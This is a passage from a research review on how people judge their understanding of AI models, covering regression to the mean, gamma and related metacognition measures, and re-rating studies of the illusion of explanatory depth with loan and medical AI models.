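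### Regression to the mean

A bias score is calculated partly from the test score, so luck on the test can make people seem overconfident or underconfident when they aren't. Suppose 100 people take a ten-question test on a model they understand equally well. Each has a 60% chance of predicting any given output and correctly expects to get six right. Their scores will still vary by luck. The lowest-scoring quarter will average about 4.1 and seem overconfident by nearly two questions, while the highest-scoring quarter will average about 7.9 and seem underconfident by as much. If everyone took a second test, both groups would average about six, and their average biases would be close to zero.

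Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People with extreme scores have usually had some good or bad luck, which on average they won't have again.

This pattern closely resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which low scorers greatly overestimate their performance and high scorers slightly underestimate theirs. In 2002, the psychologists Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued that regression, combined with most people's belief that they are better than average, could account for much of the effect. Regression makes low scorers look overconfident and high scorers look underconfident. The belief in being above average raises everyone's estimates, which increases the low scorers' error and nearly cancels the high scorers' error. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski argued in 2020 that the effect is mostly a statistical artefact. Fernandes and colleagues reply that others have replicated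 it in large samples, but regression would occur in those samples too, so their size doesn't settle the matter by itself.

In He and colleagues' study, 73% of the lowest-scoring quarter overestimated their score, compared with 11% of the highest-scoring quarter. The test had only six questions, so luck strongly affects who lands in which quarter, and anyone who got all six right could not overestimate their score.

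The same problem affects their test of a remedy. Some participants took a four-question tutorial that showed them their mistakes and explained the right answers. Afterward, their estimates were off by 1.14 questions on average, down from 1.67. But He and colleagues included only people whose first estimate was off by at least one question, and those people's error would probably have shrunk without a tutorial. The researchers had groups that took no tutorial but did not use them in this comparison.

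The tutorial also seemed to harm people who had underestimated themselves. Their accuracy fell from 73% to 55%, while the accuracy of people who had overestimated themselves rose from 46% to 51%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the underestimators too sure of themselves, or made them less willing to rely on the AI by showing it make mistakes. Regression to the mean would also produce these changes, because people who underestimate their score tend to have scored unusually well and will usually do worse on the next six questions. Across all participants, the tutorial made no significant difference to accuracy on the second set of questions.

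Regression also affects correlations. In Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment, people with higher scores had lower biases, with a correlation of −0.43. We can work this figure out without knowing anything else about the participants:

correlation of bias with score = (r × spread of estimates − spread of scores) / spread of biases.

Here r is the correlation between people's estimates and their scores, which was 0.32. The standard deviations are 3.72 for the estimates, 2.88 for the scores and 3.91 for the difference between them (estimate minus score). The resulting correlation between scores and that difference is −0.43. If the estimates had been unrelated to the scores, it would have been stronger, at about −0.61. The 0.32 is the informative number, because it measures how far people who did better also thought they had done better.

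*Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which examines how Canadian adults judged their performance on a skills assessment, doesn't use a difference score for this reason. It treats overconfidence about the assessment only as a proxy for the risk of trusting AI too much, since the assessment had no questions about AI.

Fernandes and colleagues tried to avoid the distortion from regression to the mean by using a statistical model that estimates each person's underlying skill. One parameter measures how much people overrate themselves in general, and another measures how far their estimates fail to follow their skill. When the second parameter is 1, estimates rise in step with skill. Higher values mean flatter estimates, which produce the Dunning-Kruger pattern. In the second experiment, this parameter was 1.53 for people who worked alone and 1.13 for those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group's value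 was not distinguishable from 1, and the researchers concluded that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappears when people use AI.

That doesn't mean AI users judged their own performance better. In the first experiment, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated by about 4.5 problems and the highest by 1.7. The groups were meant to be quarters, but so many people got 14 or 15 problems right that they held 110, 59, 55 and 22 people. ChatGPT had narrowed the spread of scores, which left smaller differences for people's estimates to track. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled but still unaware of how they were doing.

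A simpler way to remove the effect of luck is to split the test in two, sort people by their scores on one half, and calculate their bias on the other. In the example of 100 equally able people, every group's bias would then average zero. If low scorers still overestimated more, bad luck couldn't be the reason. The reason could still be that everyone gives a similar estimate whatever their skill, but that would reflect a real lack of knowledge about their own understanding.

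### Readers, learners and users of a model

Readers are often overconfident, but not always. *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (Withall, Mensink and Rapp, 2025) had people read about natural selection or an unrelated topic. Those who read about natural selection became more confident in their knowledge of it, and the increase matched what they had learned. Warning people that the topic was complex did not change their confidence, but testing them before they read and giving them feedback on their results improved their calibration. Someone learning about a model could get similar feedback by predicting a few of its outputs and comparing the predictions with what it produces.

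People can also underestimate themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) asked 704 people to predict their score on a six-question test. It subtracts the predicted score from the actual one, so positive numbers mean underestimation, the reverse of the usual bias score. With the sign flipped to match the usual score, average bias ranged from −0.53 to −0.93 questions, or −9 to −16 percentage points, across five groups with and without AI assistance. The differences between the groups were not significant. Participants were judging their own learning, not their understanding of an AI.

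Researchers studying how well people understand a model have mostly collected ratings and predictions in different units. Hong and Roth came closer to a bias score by asking people how confident they were in each prediction of GPT-4's answers. The table shows people's average confidence ratings (3.21 out of 5 without GPT-4's explanation and 4.38 with it), converted to percentages in two ways, minus their accuracy (61.4% and 63.4%).

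| Conversion | Bias without explanation | Bias with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 means 0%, 5 means 100% | −6 | +21 |
| 1 means 50%, 5 means 100% | +16 | +29 |

Without the explanation, people look slightly underconfident under one conversion and clearly overconfident under the other, so the data don't show which they were. With the explanation, the bias rises under both conversions. The finding that explanations increased overconfidence is therefore much better supported than any statement about how overconfident people were.

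Baer and colleagues could have obtained a bias score by also asking people before the test how many of the next 20 graphs they would predict correctly. With the least correct heatmaps, people averaged 52.5%, so someone with that accuracy who expected to get 14 right (70%) would have a bias of +17.5 points. Someone who expected to get 10 right would have a bias close to zero, and would be right to think they were guessing. A researcher could not use bias alone to distinguish this person from someone who expected to predict 19 graphs correctly and did.

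## Can people tell which parts of a model they understand?

A person can know how often they predict a model correctly without knowing which of their predictions to trust. Participant B in the last section was 70% sure on average and right 70% of the time, but was right less often when they felt more certain. A lender like B would double-check the wrong applicants. Researchers detect this problem by comparing one person's judgments with each other, using a method from experiments on reading.

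### The standard experiment

Maki and Berry (1984) and Glenberg and Epstein (1985) established the procedure. People judge how well they understand several texts and take a test on each. The researcher then correlates each person's judgments with their test scores.

*Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts* (Wiley, George and Griffin, 2025) used this design with 220 college students. Each student read six excerpts from a geoscience textbook, on topics such as caves, coal and El Niño. After each excerpt, they predicted how many of five questions about it they would get right. The questions required inference. For example, one asked in which weather patterns anchovies would do best off Peru. The excerpt on El Niño never mentioned anchovies, but a student who understood what El Niño does to the sea there could work out the answer.

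The usual measure of the match is gamma. The researcher goes through every possible pair of texts. A pair is concordant if the text with the higher judgment also has the higher score, and discordant if it has the lower score. When two judgments or two scores are equal, the pair is tied and doesn't count. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D).

The formula also works for single predictions, which are scored as either right or wrong. Participant A got five of ten cases right, so there are 25 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. A was more sure of the right answer in 12 pairs, more sure of the wrong answer in 7, and equally sure of both in 6.

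| | Concordant | Discordant | Tied | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 12 | 7 | 6 | .26 |
| Participant B | 3 | 8 | 10 | −.45 |
| A, if the answer to case 2 had been right | 16 | 3 | 5 | .68 |

Gamma is easier to interpret as a share of pairs. A ordered 12 of the 19 untied pairs correctly, or 63%, compared with 50% expected by chance. B ordered 3 of 11 correctly, or 27%.

The last row shows how unstable gamma is with ten cases, since one different answer moves A from a weak result to a strong one. Suppose someone has no idea which of their ten answers are right, gets five right, and never gives the same confidence twice. About 31% of the time, they will have a gamma of at least .44, positive or negative. B's −.45 may therefore be bad luck.

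Averages are more dependable because the luck in individual gammas largely cancels out. The mean of fifty such gammas would usually fall within about .1 of zero. Researchers can therefore learn something about readers in general from experiments with six texts, but not much about any one reader.

### How well readers order texts

Readers' judgments of how well they understand texts are only weakly related to their test scores, with an average correlation of about .24 across studies. If we treat that average as a gamma, a reader without help puts about 62 of every 100 untied pairs of texts in the right order.

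A common explanation is that people can't observe their understanding directly, so they infer it from clues. Some clues, such as whether the topic interests them, have little to do with the text they have just read. Others reflect how well they remember its wording. Neither kind reveals much about whether they could answer the question about anchovies.

Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2019), in *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, tested whether readers choose better clues for judging their understanding when they know what kind of test to expect. Readers who were told nothing, and those who expected questions about details, made judgments that predicted their scores on memory questions better than their scores on inference questions. Readers who expected inference questions made judgments that better predicted their inference scores. Telling readers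 what to expect helped even after they had finished reading, when it could no longer affect how they read, so it must have changed how they judged their understanding.

The same problem probably affects ratings of AI models. A person who agrees that they "understand how the model works" may mean they remember which details were red on the chart. If people will be tested on predicting the model's output for new applicants, researchers should tell them before they rate anything.

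Writing a summary from memory can also help, if people do it some time after reading. They have forgotten much of the wording by then, so they can better judge whether they grasped the ideas by how hard the summary is to write. *Teachers’ monitoring of students’ text comprehension* (Engelen, Camp and colleagues, 2018) cites two experiments in which delayed summaries raised college students' average gamma from .28 to .60 and from .21 to .64. Across 28 comparisons of this and similar methods, with 2,236 people, relative accuracy improved by 0.46 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain.

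Delay alone doesn't seem to help. The Chinese university students in *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval on metacomprehension* ordered texts better without a delay than with one. They did worse when they had to predict what an explanatory text would say before reading it, possibly because they knew too little about the topic.

Engelen and colleagues also found no benefit from summaries or lists of keywords among sixth-graders, whose average gamma was only .10. This may be partly because each test had only five questions, and the answers were not very consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha averaged .36). Even someone who knew exactly how well they understood each text could expect their judgments to correlate only about .6 (the square root of .36) with their scores on such a test. This is a rough figure, because the alphas come from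 comparing children with one another, but it suggests that unreliable tests make people look worse at judging their own understanding than they are. Dunlosky and Lipko warned in *Metacomprehension* that the usual experiment may itself limit accuracy.

Readers are worse at ranking texts by how well they understand them when the topics overlap, even if their average ratings and scores stay the same. The parts of one model are likely to overlap more than topics like caves and El Niño do, because the same details and calculations affect many of its outputs.

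When only some of the excerpts had illustrations, students in the study by Wiley and colleagues were especially bad at ranking the topics by how well they understood them. Their rankings were better if they drew sketches while reading. Perhaps the illustrations changed how well students felt they understood a topic without changing how well they understood it. A model that shows heatmaps for some outputs and only a label for others might mislead people in the same way, though the experiment with textbook pages can't show this.

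### Comparing parts and comparing people

Explanation studies that report a correlation between ratings and test scores usually measure it across people. Each person gives one overall rating and gets one overall score, and the researcher checks whether people who rated themselves higher also scored higher. Baer and colleagues and Schuff and colleagues both found weak correlations of this kind.

Gamma in the reading experiments is a correlation within one person, and it can have the opposite sign from the correlation across people. In an invented example, three lenders rate from 1 to 7 how well they understand how a model treats three kinds of applicant, and then predict its decisions for ten applicants of each kind.

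| | Salaried | Self-employed | Retired | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender 1 | rated 2, scored 7 | rated 3, scored 8 | rated 4, scored 9 | rated 3, scored 8 |
| Lender 2 | rated 3, scored 6 | rated 4, scored 7 | rated 5, scored 8 | rated 4, scored 7 |
| Lender 3 | rated 4, scored 5 | rated 5, scored 6 | rated 6, scored 7 | rated 5, scored 6 |

Every lender's ratings put the three kinds in the same order as their scores, so each lender has a gamma of 1. Across lenders, the correlation between average rating and average score is −1, because the lender who gives the lowest ratings understands the model best. If the researcher ignored which lender gave each rating and correlated all nine pairs of ratings and scores, the result would be exactly 0.

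Which correlation is more useful depends on what it is used for. A bank choosing one employee to oversee the model needs to know whether the people who claim to understand it really do. That employee then needs to know which of the model's decisions to check, and only the within-person correlation shows whether they can tell.

Teachers seem to show roughly the reverse pattern. Engelen and colleagues cite an analysis of 75 studies in which teachers' judgments of their students correlated at .63 with the students' achievement. In their own experiment, 14 teachers judged how well each student had understood each of six texts, and the average correlation between judged and actual understanding within a student was −.02. The comparison isn't entirely fair because short tests measure differences between children better than differences in how well one child understood each text. But a teacher can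 clearly know who the good readers are without knowing which text a child has misunderstood.

The way people use rating scales also affects the two correlations differently. Some people never choose more than 5 out of 7, however much they understand. This adds noise to comparisons between people but doesn't change how one person ranks the parts of a model. A weak correlation across people is therefore poor evidence that individuals can't tell which parts they understand.

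### How gamma can mislead

Gamma became popular partly because it requires few assumptions. It uses only the order of the judgments, so one person's 80% need not mean the same as another's. Spellman, Bloomfield and Bjork (2008), in *Measuring Memory and Metamemory*, analyse the problems of using gamma to assess what people have learned. Their work concerns memory, where people typically study word pairs such as "ocean–tree" and judge how well they have learned them, but they expect the lessons to apply widely.

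Gamma can't be calculated for someone who rates every part the same, or who gets every answer right or every answer wrong, because every pair is then tied. Wiley and colleagues excluded 32 of their 220 students because of constant ratings and missing data. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from 2,533 people in memory experiments and excluded 105 who gave constant judgments or remembered everything or nothing. People who rate everything the same may be the ones who can't tell what they understand, so those who remain may not be representative.

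**Ties and the use of the scale.** Masson and Rotello (2009) showed that under realistic conditions the measured gamma differs systematically from its true value, because it depends on how people use the confidence scale. For example, felt certainty might follow two bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, with the first centred one standard deviation higher. If people report their certainty on a very fine scale, gamma is then about .52.

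Now suppose people can only say "sure" or "unsure". Someone who is sure of 69.1% of their right answers and 30.9% of their wrong ones has a gamma of .67. A more cautious person with the same underlying certainty might be sure of only 15.9% of their right answers and 2.3% of their wrong ones, giving a gamma of .78. Neither is any better than before at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The coarse scale turns many of the hard-to-order pairs into ties, which don't count toward gamma, and the cautious person's threshold leaves mostly pairs that are easy to order.

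**Lucky guesses.** Two hypothetical people take a 20-question yes-or-no test. Both can tell perfectly which outputs they know and which they are guessing, and their guesses are right half the time.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs they know | 4 | 12 |
| Lucky guesses | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong guesses | 8 | 4 |
| Gamma if they rate every guess at 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Average gamma if their ratings of guesses vary between 50% and 60% | .33 | .75 |

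In the last row, every pair of a known output and a wrong guess is concordant, while pairs of two guesses are concordant only half the time. The average gamma then works out as the share of right answers that weren't lucky, which is 4 of 12 for Person 1 and 12 of 16 for Person 2. For a yes-or-no test this comes to

expected gamma = 2 − 1 / accuracy.

Accuracy is often low in explanation studies, so guessing can lower gamma considerably. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the group that predicted best had an average accuracy of 69%. Someone with that accuracy and perfect knowledge of their own limits would have an expected gamma of only .55. A better explanation can also raise gamma just by reducing the number of guesses. A researcher might then conclude that the explanation had taught people to recognise the limits of their understanding when it had only taught them more about the model.

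People are less likely to succeed by guessing on tests where they produce an answer. In a model study, they could set a slider to the estimate they expect, or change an input until the output flips, instead of choosing between "approve" and "reject".

Removing the guesses from a measure can even reverse the sign of a result. Researchers had often found that good learners were also good at judging what they had learned, but Hu and colleagues point out that tests with a choice of answers produce this pattern artificially. They pooled only experiments in which people had to recall the material, 43 results from 2,406 people, and found a slight negative correlation (−.10). The best learners remembered more of the items they had expected to forget. The effect is small and comes from memory for things like word lists and pictures, so it is weak evidence about understanding a model.

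Gamma depends on which cases a test includes. In the earlier example, a lender believed that a model rejects applicants whose debts exceed 60% of their income, when the limit is really 40%. Suppose the lender feels surer the further an applicant is from 60%. On a test with debts of 10, 20, 30, 45, 50, 55, 65, 80 and 90%, the lender is wrong about the applicants at 45, 50 and 55%. Most of the others are further from 60%, so the lender is surer of them, and gamma is .76. On a test with debts of 45, 50, 55, 62, 65 and 70%, the lender is wrong about the same three applicants, but the others are now mostly closer to 60%. The lender is therefore generally surer of the wrong answers, and gamma is −.71.

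The lender's belief and confidence are the same in both tests. The lender doesn't know they have the rule wrong, even though the first result might suggest that they know their own limits well. Researchers have to choose cases to match the use they care about, for both gamma and the bias score.

### Alternatives to gamma

One alternative is the Pearson correlation, which uses the size of the differences between ratings as well as their order. It assumes that the step from 60% to 70% means as much as the step from 80% to 90%, which is reasonable for predicted scores but less so for agreement with a statement.

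Another is the area under the type 2 ROC curve. The curve plots the share of right answers that are above each confidence level against the share of wrong answers above it. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer felt surer than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

area = (C + half the tied pairs) / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

The table shows these measures for the same two participants.

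| | Gamma | Pearson correlation | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .26 | .18 | .60 |
| A, if the answer to case 2 had been right | .68 | .48 | .77 |
| B | −.45 | −.22 | .38 |
| No ability to tell | 0 | 0 | .50 |

All three measures give a higher score to the person who ordered their answers better, and changing one answer shifts all three a lot. The area has the advantage of keeping ties, so a person who gives every case the same confidence scores .50 instead of being dropped from the analysis. It doesn't solve the problem of guessing, because Person 1 and Person 2 would still score .67 and .88.

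Researchers use meta-d′ to try to account for how hard the task was. It builds on d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which measures how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case. If a lender predicts "approve" for 69.1% of the applicants a model approves and for 30.9% of those it rejects, their d′ is 1. Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal judge would need for their confidence to separate right from wrong answers as well as this lender's does. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-Ratio. A value of 1 means that the lender's confidence uses all the information behind their predictions, and lower values mean that some of it is lost.

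The calculation assumes that people make mistakes because their evidence is noisy, as when they look at a faint picture. A lender with the wrong rule for how a model behaves makes the same mistake every time and may be sure of it, so the measure may fit errors about a model less well than errors of perception.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on six large sets of data from perception tasks, such as deciding whether a grid contained more Xs or Os. To test the measures' validity, Rahnev took a few answers and lowered the confidence ratings of the right ones by a point and raised those of the wrong ones. Scores on all 17 measures fell, so each detects when confidence matches accuracy less well.

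The measures differed much more in how much they depended on task difficulty. From the hardest to the easiest images, gamma rose by 2.95 standard deviations, the most of any measure, although there was little reason for people's ability to judge themselves to change. The area and the Pearson correlation also rose, by 2.29 and 1.34, while the M-Ratio fell by only 0.18. Gamma also tended to fall when Rahnev recoded the ratings towards higher confidence, which supports Masson and Rotello's objection.

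The M-Ratio is still hard to use in studies of explanations. It becomes unstable when d′ is near zero, and Rahnev advises aiming for a d′ above 1, or about 69% accuracy on a two-choice task. Few groups in Baer and colleagues' experiment came close to that level. The M-Ratio is also defined only for two possible answers, so it doesn't apply to a test like the loan study's, where people chose among several estimates.

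The biggest obstacle is the number of questions each person must answer. Rahnev calculated each measure twice for every person, once from the odd-numbered answers and once from the even-numbered ones. The two results correlated at .86 on average with 100 answers, but only at .42 with 50. Rahnev recommends at least 100 answers per person, and at least 400 for comparing individuals. Even with 400, a person's M-Ratio on one day only moderately predicted it on another (.42). Gamma was more consistent (.71), but that may be because it partly measures people's skill at the task, and their skill was stable. Rahnev expects the results to apply beyond perception, though this needs testing.

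Baer and colleagues' test had 20 questions, too few for any of these measures to reliably identify which participants knew their own limits. The study could still have estimated the average for a group.

Researchers can make better use of short tests by analysing everyone's answers together in a hierarchical model, which estimates the typical relation between confidence and correctness and how much people differ from it. A simple version is

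log odds of a right answer = person's skill + question's easiness + slope × (confidence − that person's average confidence).

The slope measures ordering, and the model can let it vary between people. Individual estimates based on little data move towards the group's average, so one lucky answer counts for less. Because the model subtracts each person's average confidence, a person who is confident about everything doesn't affect the slope. People with constant ratings or perfect scores can stay in the analysis. The model doesn't correct for lucky guesses unless the researcher adds them to the formula, and it can't show what people would do on kinds of cases that the test left out.

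### Cases, kinds of input or whole models

When people read separate texts about caves and coal, each text is an obvious unit for them to judge. With an AI model, researchers have to choose the units.

| Unit | What the person judges | What the researcher tests |
|---|---|---|
| One case | "I am 80% sure the model will reject this applicant" | Whether it does |
| One kind of input | "I understand how the model treats self-employed applicants" | The share of such applicants they predict correctly |
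| One model | "I understand how this model works" | The share of its outputs they predict correctly |

Confidence ratings for single predictions are the easiest to collect, since people are already making the predictions. They help show whether someone knows when to trust their own prediction. But people are rating an answer they have just given, and may notice only that it was hard to reach. In the standard experiment, readers judge their understanding before they see the questions.

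Kinds of input are the closest equivalent to texts, and using them would show whether a lender knows which applicants to pass to a colleague. People's understanding of a model can vary a lot from one kind of input to another. In Hong and Roth's study, people predicted GPT-4's answers far better on some types of changed question than on others.

The researcher has to decide how to divide cases into kinds, and the model may not treat those kinds differently. If it applies the same rule to self-employed and retired applicants, a person who understands how it treats one group understands how it treats both, and any difference between the person's scores on the two groups is due to chance. Testing people on kinds that the model does treat differently would avoid this, but the researcher has to know the model well enough to find them.

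A person may also rank the kinds of question correctly by recognizing which ones anybody would find difficult, without knowing anything about their own understanding. A researcher can check for this by correlating each person's ratings with other people's scores. If the ratings predict other people's scores as well as the person's own, they reflect how hard each kind of question is. Such ratings can still help a lender decide what to check, but they aren't evidence that the lender is monitoring their own understanding.

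Comparing whole models suits people who use several and have to decide which to rely on without checking. Truss and colleagues came close to this design by having people rate their understanding of seven models, but they had no test scores to correlate with the ratings. The models also dealt with different subjects, so a person could have rated their understanding of the credit-risk model highly because they knew about banking. Using several models that do the same job would separate understanding of a model from knowledge of its subject, but the models would probably be harder to tell apart, as overlapping texts are.

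No published study of explanations appears to have correlated each person's ratings of how well they understand different parts of a model with their scores on those parts. Hong and Roth asked for confidence in each prediction, so data like theirs could show whether people were surer when they were right. They found that explanations raised average confidence far more than accuracy, but people could have become overconfident overall while still being more confident in their correct answers.

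In a study with six kinds of input and ten questions on each, every person would make 60 predictions, fewer than the 72 in the *CoAX* experiment by Rawshan and colleagues. Fifty people would be enough to estimate the average gamma for those six kinds to within about .1. Researchers would have to repeat the test with other kinds of input and other models before claiming that people can generally tell what they understand about models.

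## What does a fall in self-ratings after an attempted explanation show?

In a re-rating study, people rate how well they understand something, try to explain it or take a test on it, and then rate their understanding again. A researcher can subtract one rating from the other because they are on the same scale, whereas a rating and a test score are usually in different units. The second rating is usually lower, and researchers tend to conclude that the attempt exposed overconfidence. That conclusion is right only if the second rating is more accurate, and the ratings alone can't show whether it is.

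### The original procedure

Rozenblit and Keil published the method in 2002. In their experiments, people rated their understanding of 48 everyday things, such as zippers, and then tried to explain four of them. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, describes how they trained people to use the scale by showing them sample explanations of a crossbow at levels 1, 4 and 7. People rated their understanding again right after each explanation, and again at the end, after reading an expert's account.

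Wilson and Marsh (2024), in *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, adapted the explanation instructions to ask for "one continuous chain from start to finish", with each step causing the next. This leaves little room to write about what a can opener is for or how to hold it.

The fall was largely confined to mechanisms. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the illusion as absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories. If people had lowered their ratings only because they were asked twice, or because they had boasted about everything at first, their ratings for naming national capitals and cooking pasta should have fallen as well.

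Chromik and colleagues list four reasons that Rozenblit and Keil gave for the illusion. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. They mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the parts work together. They don't know what a complete explanation would contain, though they do know what it takes to name a capital. And they rarely practise explaining complicated things. All four could apply to an AI model. A lender who has studied a table of SHAP explanations can name the details the model uses and remember which ones were red, and may mistake this for knowing how the model combines them.

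Later experiments have found a less clear contrast between mechanisms and other kinds of knowledge. In the thesis *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (2024), Ethan Meyers found that ratings fell for familiar film plots but not for common procedures. When Meyers added procedures to a design that had previously produced a fall, ratings no longer fell. How far people lower their ratings therefore depends partly on what else they are rating. A study that asks only about an AI model might get a different result from one that also asks about things people know well.

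### Re-rating with a loan model

The closest equivalent for AI is the loan study by Chromik and colleagues. Their model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. A person can read any one tree but can't follow all of them together. They built the model from seven details in a public set of 614 loan requests, and it judged 83% of the requests held back for testing correctly.

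The study ran twice, once with 40 people from a university mailing list, who took part by video call with a moderator, and once with 107 people with university degrees, who took part online on their own. Most people in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI. Everyone learned a rating scale on which 1 meant being able to name the details the model uses and what it predicts, and 7 meant knowing how much each particular value counts and how values might interact.

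The online group first spent about five minutes with a table of applicants and the model's estimates, without explanations. Both groups then explored the table with the SHAP colours for up to ten minutes. They could load new applicants or invent one to see the model's estimate. Next, they wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model works overall and answered the eight prediction questions. Finally, they saw their answers beside the model's, with a SHAP explanation of each case and the number of their eight answers that matched. They rated their understanding after every stage.

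| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | With a moderator (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing estimates only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The SHAP colours raised online ratings by 0.42. Writing an explanation lowered ratings significantly only in the group with a moderator, where 19 of the 40 people lowered theirs by at least a point. Online, 27 of 107 did, and the average rating hardly changed. Answering the prediction questions made no significant difference in either group. Seeing the results lowered ratings in both groups, by 0.37 with a moderator and by 0.99 online, where two-thirds of people lowered theirs.

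Chromik and colleagues think the moderator got people to think harder. People on the video call wrote for 10.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.7 minutes online, and had explored the explanations for more than twice as long. But people may also rate themselves more modestly when someone has just watched them struggle. The online group had already given one more rating and may have wanted to appear consistent. The two groups also came from different places, so the study can't separate these possible causes.

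People's ratings stayed up after the prediction questions even though they had answered most of them wrongly. Six questions asked them to place an applicant's risk in one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 81–100%, and two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. People averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight with a moderator and 2.66 online, about one more than they would have got by guessing. They got no feedback while answering, and arriving at an answer may feel much the same whether or not it is right. Asking people to re-rate their understanding after a test is therefore a weak way to expose overconfidence if they haven't seen their results.

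Six people thought aloud while they explored the table, and their comments show how someone can hold a mistaken idea until something contradicts it. One soon decided that "credit history correlates with the prediction without dependencies", then loaded more applicants and found one that didn't fit. Another noticed an unusually strong colour in one cell and concluded that the details must interact. Someone who never came across such a case had no reason to doubt their rule until they saw the results.

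### How much the results could tell people

The number of right answers was good evidence about the groups but poor evidence about any one person. If everyone in the online group had understood the model equally well and all eight questions had been equally hard, chance alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 1.3. The actual standard deviation was 1.20 in that group and 1.05 in the group with a moderator, so the scores are no evidence that some people understood the model better than others. People with fewer right answers still tended to lower their ratings more, but many of them may have been reacting to bad luck.

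Counting only answers in the right range may also have made people look worse than they were. Online answers were off by 1.22 ranges on average, compared with 1.7 for guessing. If the model estimated an applicant's risk at 29%, someone who answered 0–20% was close but got no credit. So a person told that they matched the AI on two of eight questions might conclude that they understood almost nothing.

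In the online group, people's last rating (3.64) was lower than their rating before they saw any explanations (4.33). The early rating was probably too high, or a 4 had come to mean something else to them. A real drop in understanding is less likely, because they gave the early rating after five minutes with only the model's estimates, and the last one after studying its explanations and the answers to the test.

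### Understanding an AI and understanding a human expert

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, ran five experiments with 2,699 people to find out why patients are reluctant to use medical AI. They report that people had an illusion of understanding how human providers make medical decisions. People saw algorithms as black boxes and said they understood them much less well.

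A poster, Cadario (2020), gives figures from one of these studies. On a seven-point scale, people rated their understanding at 5.31 for a human provider and 4.20 for an algorithm. In a group that received an intervention to improve understanding, the ratings were 5.79 and 5.71. Willingness to use the algorithm was also higher with the intervention (5.31, compared with 4.61 without it) and about equal to willingness to use the human. These figures show how far a short intervention can change people's ratings of how well they understand an algorithm, but not whether they could predict its decisions any better.

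In a related argument, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) propose that people have an intuitive idea of how they would make a decision, and project it onto other people more than onto algorithms. People therefore feel they understand a judge or doctor better than a program, although the reasoning of both is hidden from them. The *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* describe further experiments on how much transparency people demand of human and algorithmic decision-makers.

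These studies suggest that people rate their understanding of AI low from the start, rather than overrating it, and a low first rating limits how far the second can fall. Someone who rates their understanding of an algorithm at 2 on a scale that starts at 1 can drop by only one point, however little they know. A small fall for an algorithm and a large one for a doctor would therefore not mean that people understand the algorithm better.

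The comparison may give a different result for chatbots. People who read a model's reasoning in ordinary sentences may project their own way of thinking onto it, as they do with other people, and so start with high ratings. That would fit what Levy and colleagues found when readers tried to tell which sentences in a model's reasoning mattered, but their study asked people to predict their scores and did not include a second rating.

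### Explaining one thing and losing confidence in another

In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023), people rated how well they understood six things, tried to explain one, and rated all six again. Ratings also fell for the five they had not explained. Discovering gaps in what they know about a zipper wouldn't explain why people lower their ratings for snow. In two of the experiments, another group copied out an explanation instead of writing one, and their ratings fell too, by about half as much.

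This is a serious problem for the usual interpretation of re-rating. If people explain a loan model and their self-ratings drop by a point, a researcher can't tell how much of the drop is specific to the loan model. Their ratings might also have dropped somewhat if they had explained a zipper or just copied a paragraph.

Wilson objects that people in these experiments gave all their second ratings on the same page, which may have led them to compare the things they were rating. Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated each thing right after explaining it, with nothing else in view. Wilson also notes that the main analysis averaged across things that people rated very differently, and that Meyers et al. themselves warn against using that analysis to compare the fall in ratings for explained and unexplained things.

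Wilson and Marsh had already run a similar test with the original instructions when they learned of this work. They analysed data from 69 students who rated their understanding of 12 household devices. The students then explained six of the devices one at a time, rating each again after explaining it, and finally rated the other six again one at a time. The average rating across all the devices fell from 4.12 to 3.40. Both sets of devices had about the same average rating at first. Based on each set's averages, ratings fell by about 0.5 points for the devices students explained and about 0.9 for those they didn't.

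Ratings of unexplained devices fell even more without the shared page, so the objection about that page doesn't save the usual interpretation. But students always rated the unexplained devices last, after six attempts at explaining. If each attempt lowers confidence a little, ratings made at the end of the session will fall most. Explaining a device may also remind people of things they do know about it, which would limit the fall in its rating. Wilson and Marsh would have needed to vary the order to separate these possibilities.

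The loss of confidence can last. In a second experiment, Wilson had 133 students return after seven to ten days. Their ratings for the devices they had explained had recovered slightly but were still below the original level. These ratings averaged 3.13, compared with 3.04 for devices they had rated but not explained in the first session. Ratings for six devices that were new in the second session averaged 2.91, and explaining them lowered the average only to 2.82, a change that could have been due to chance.

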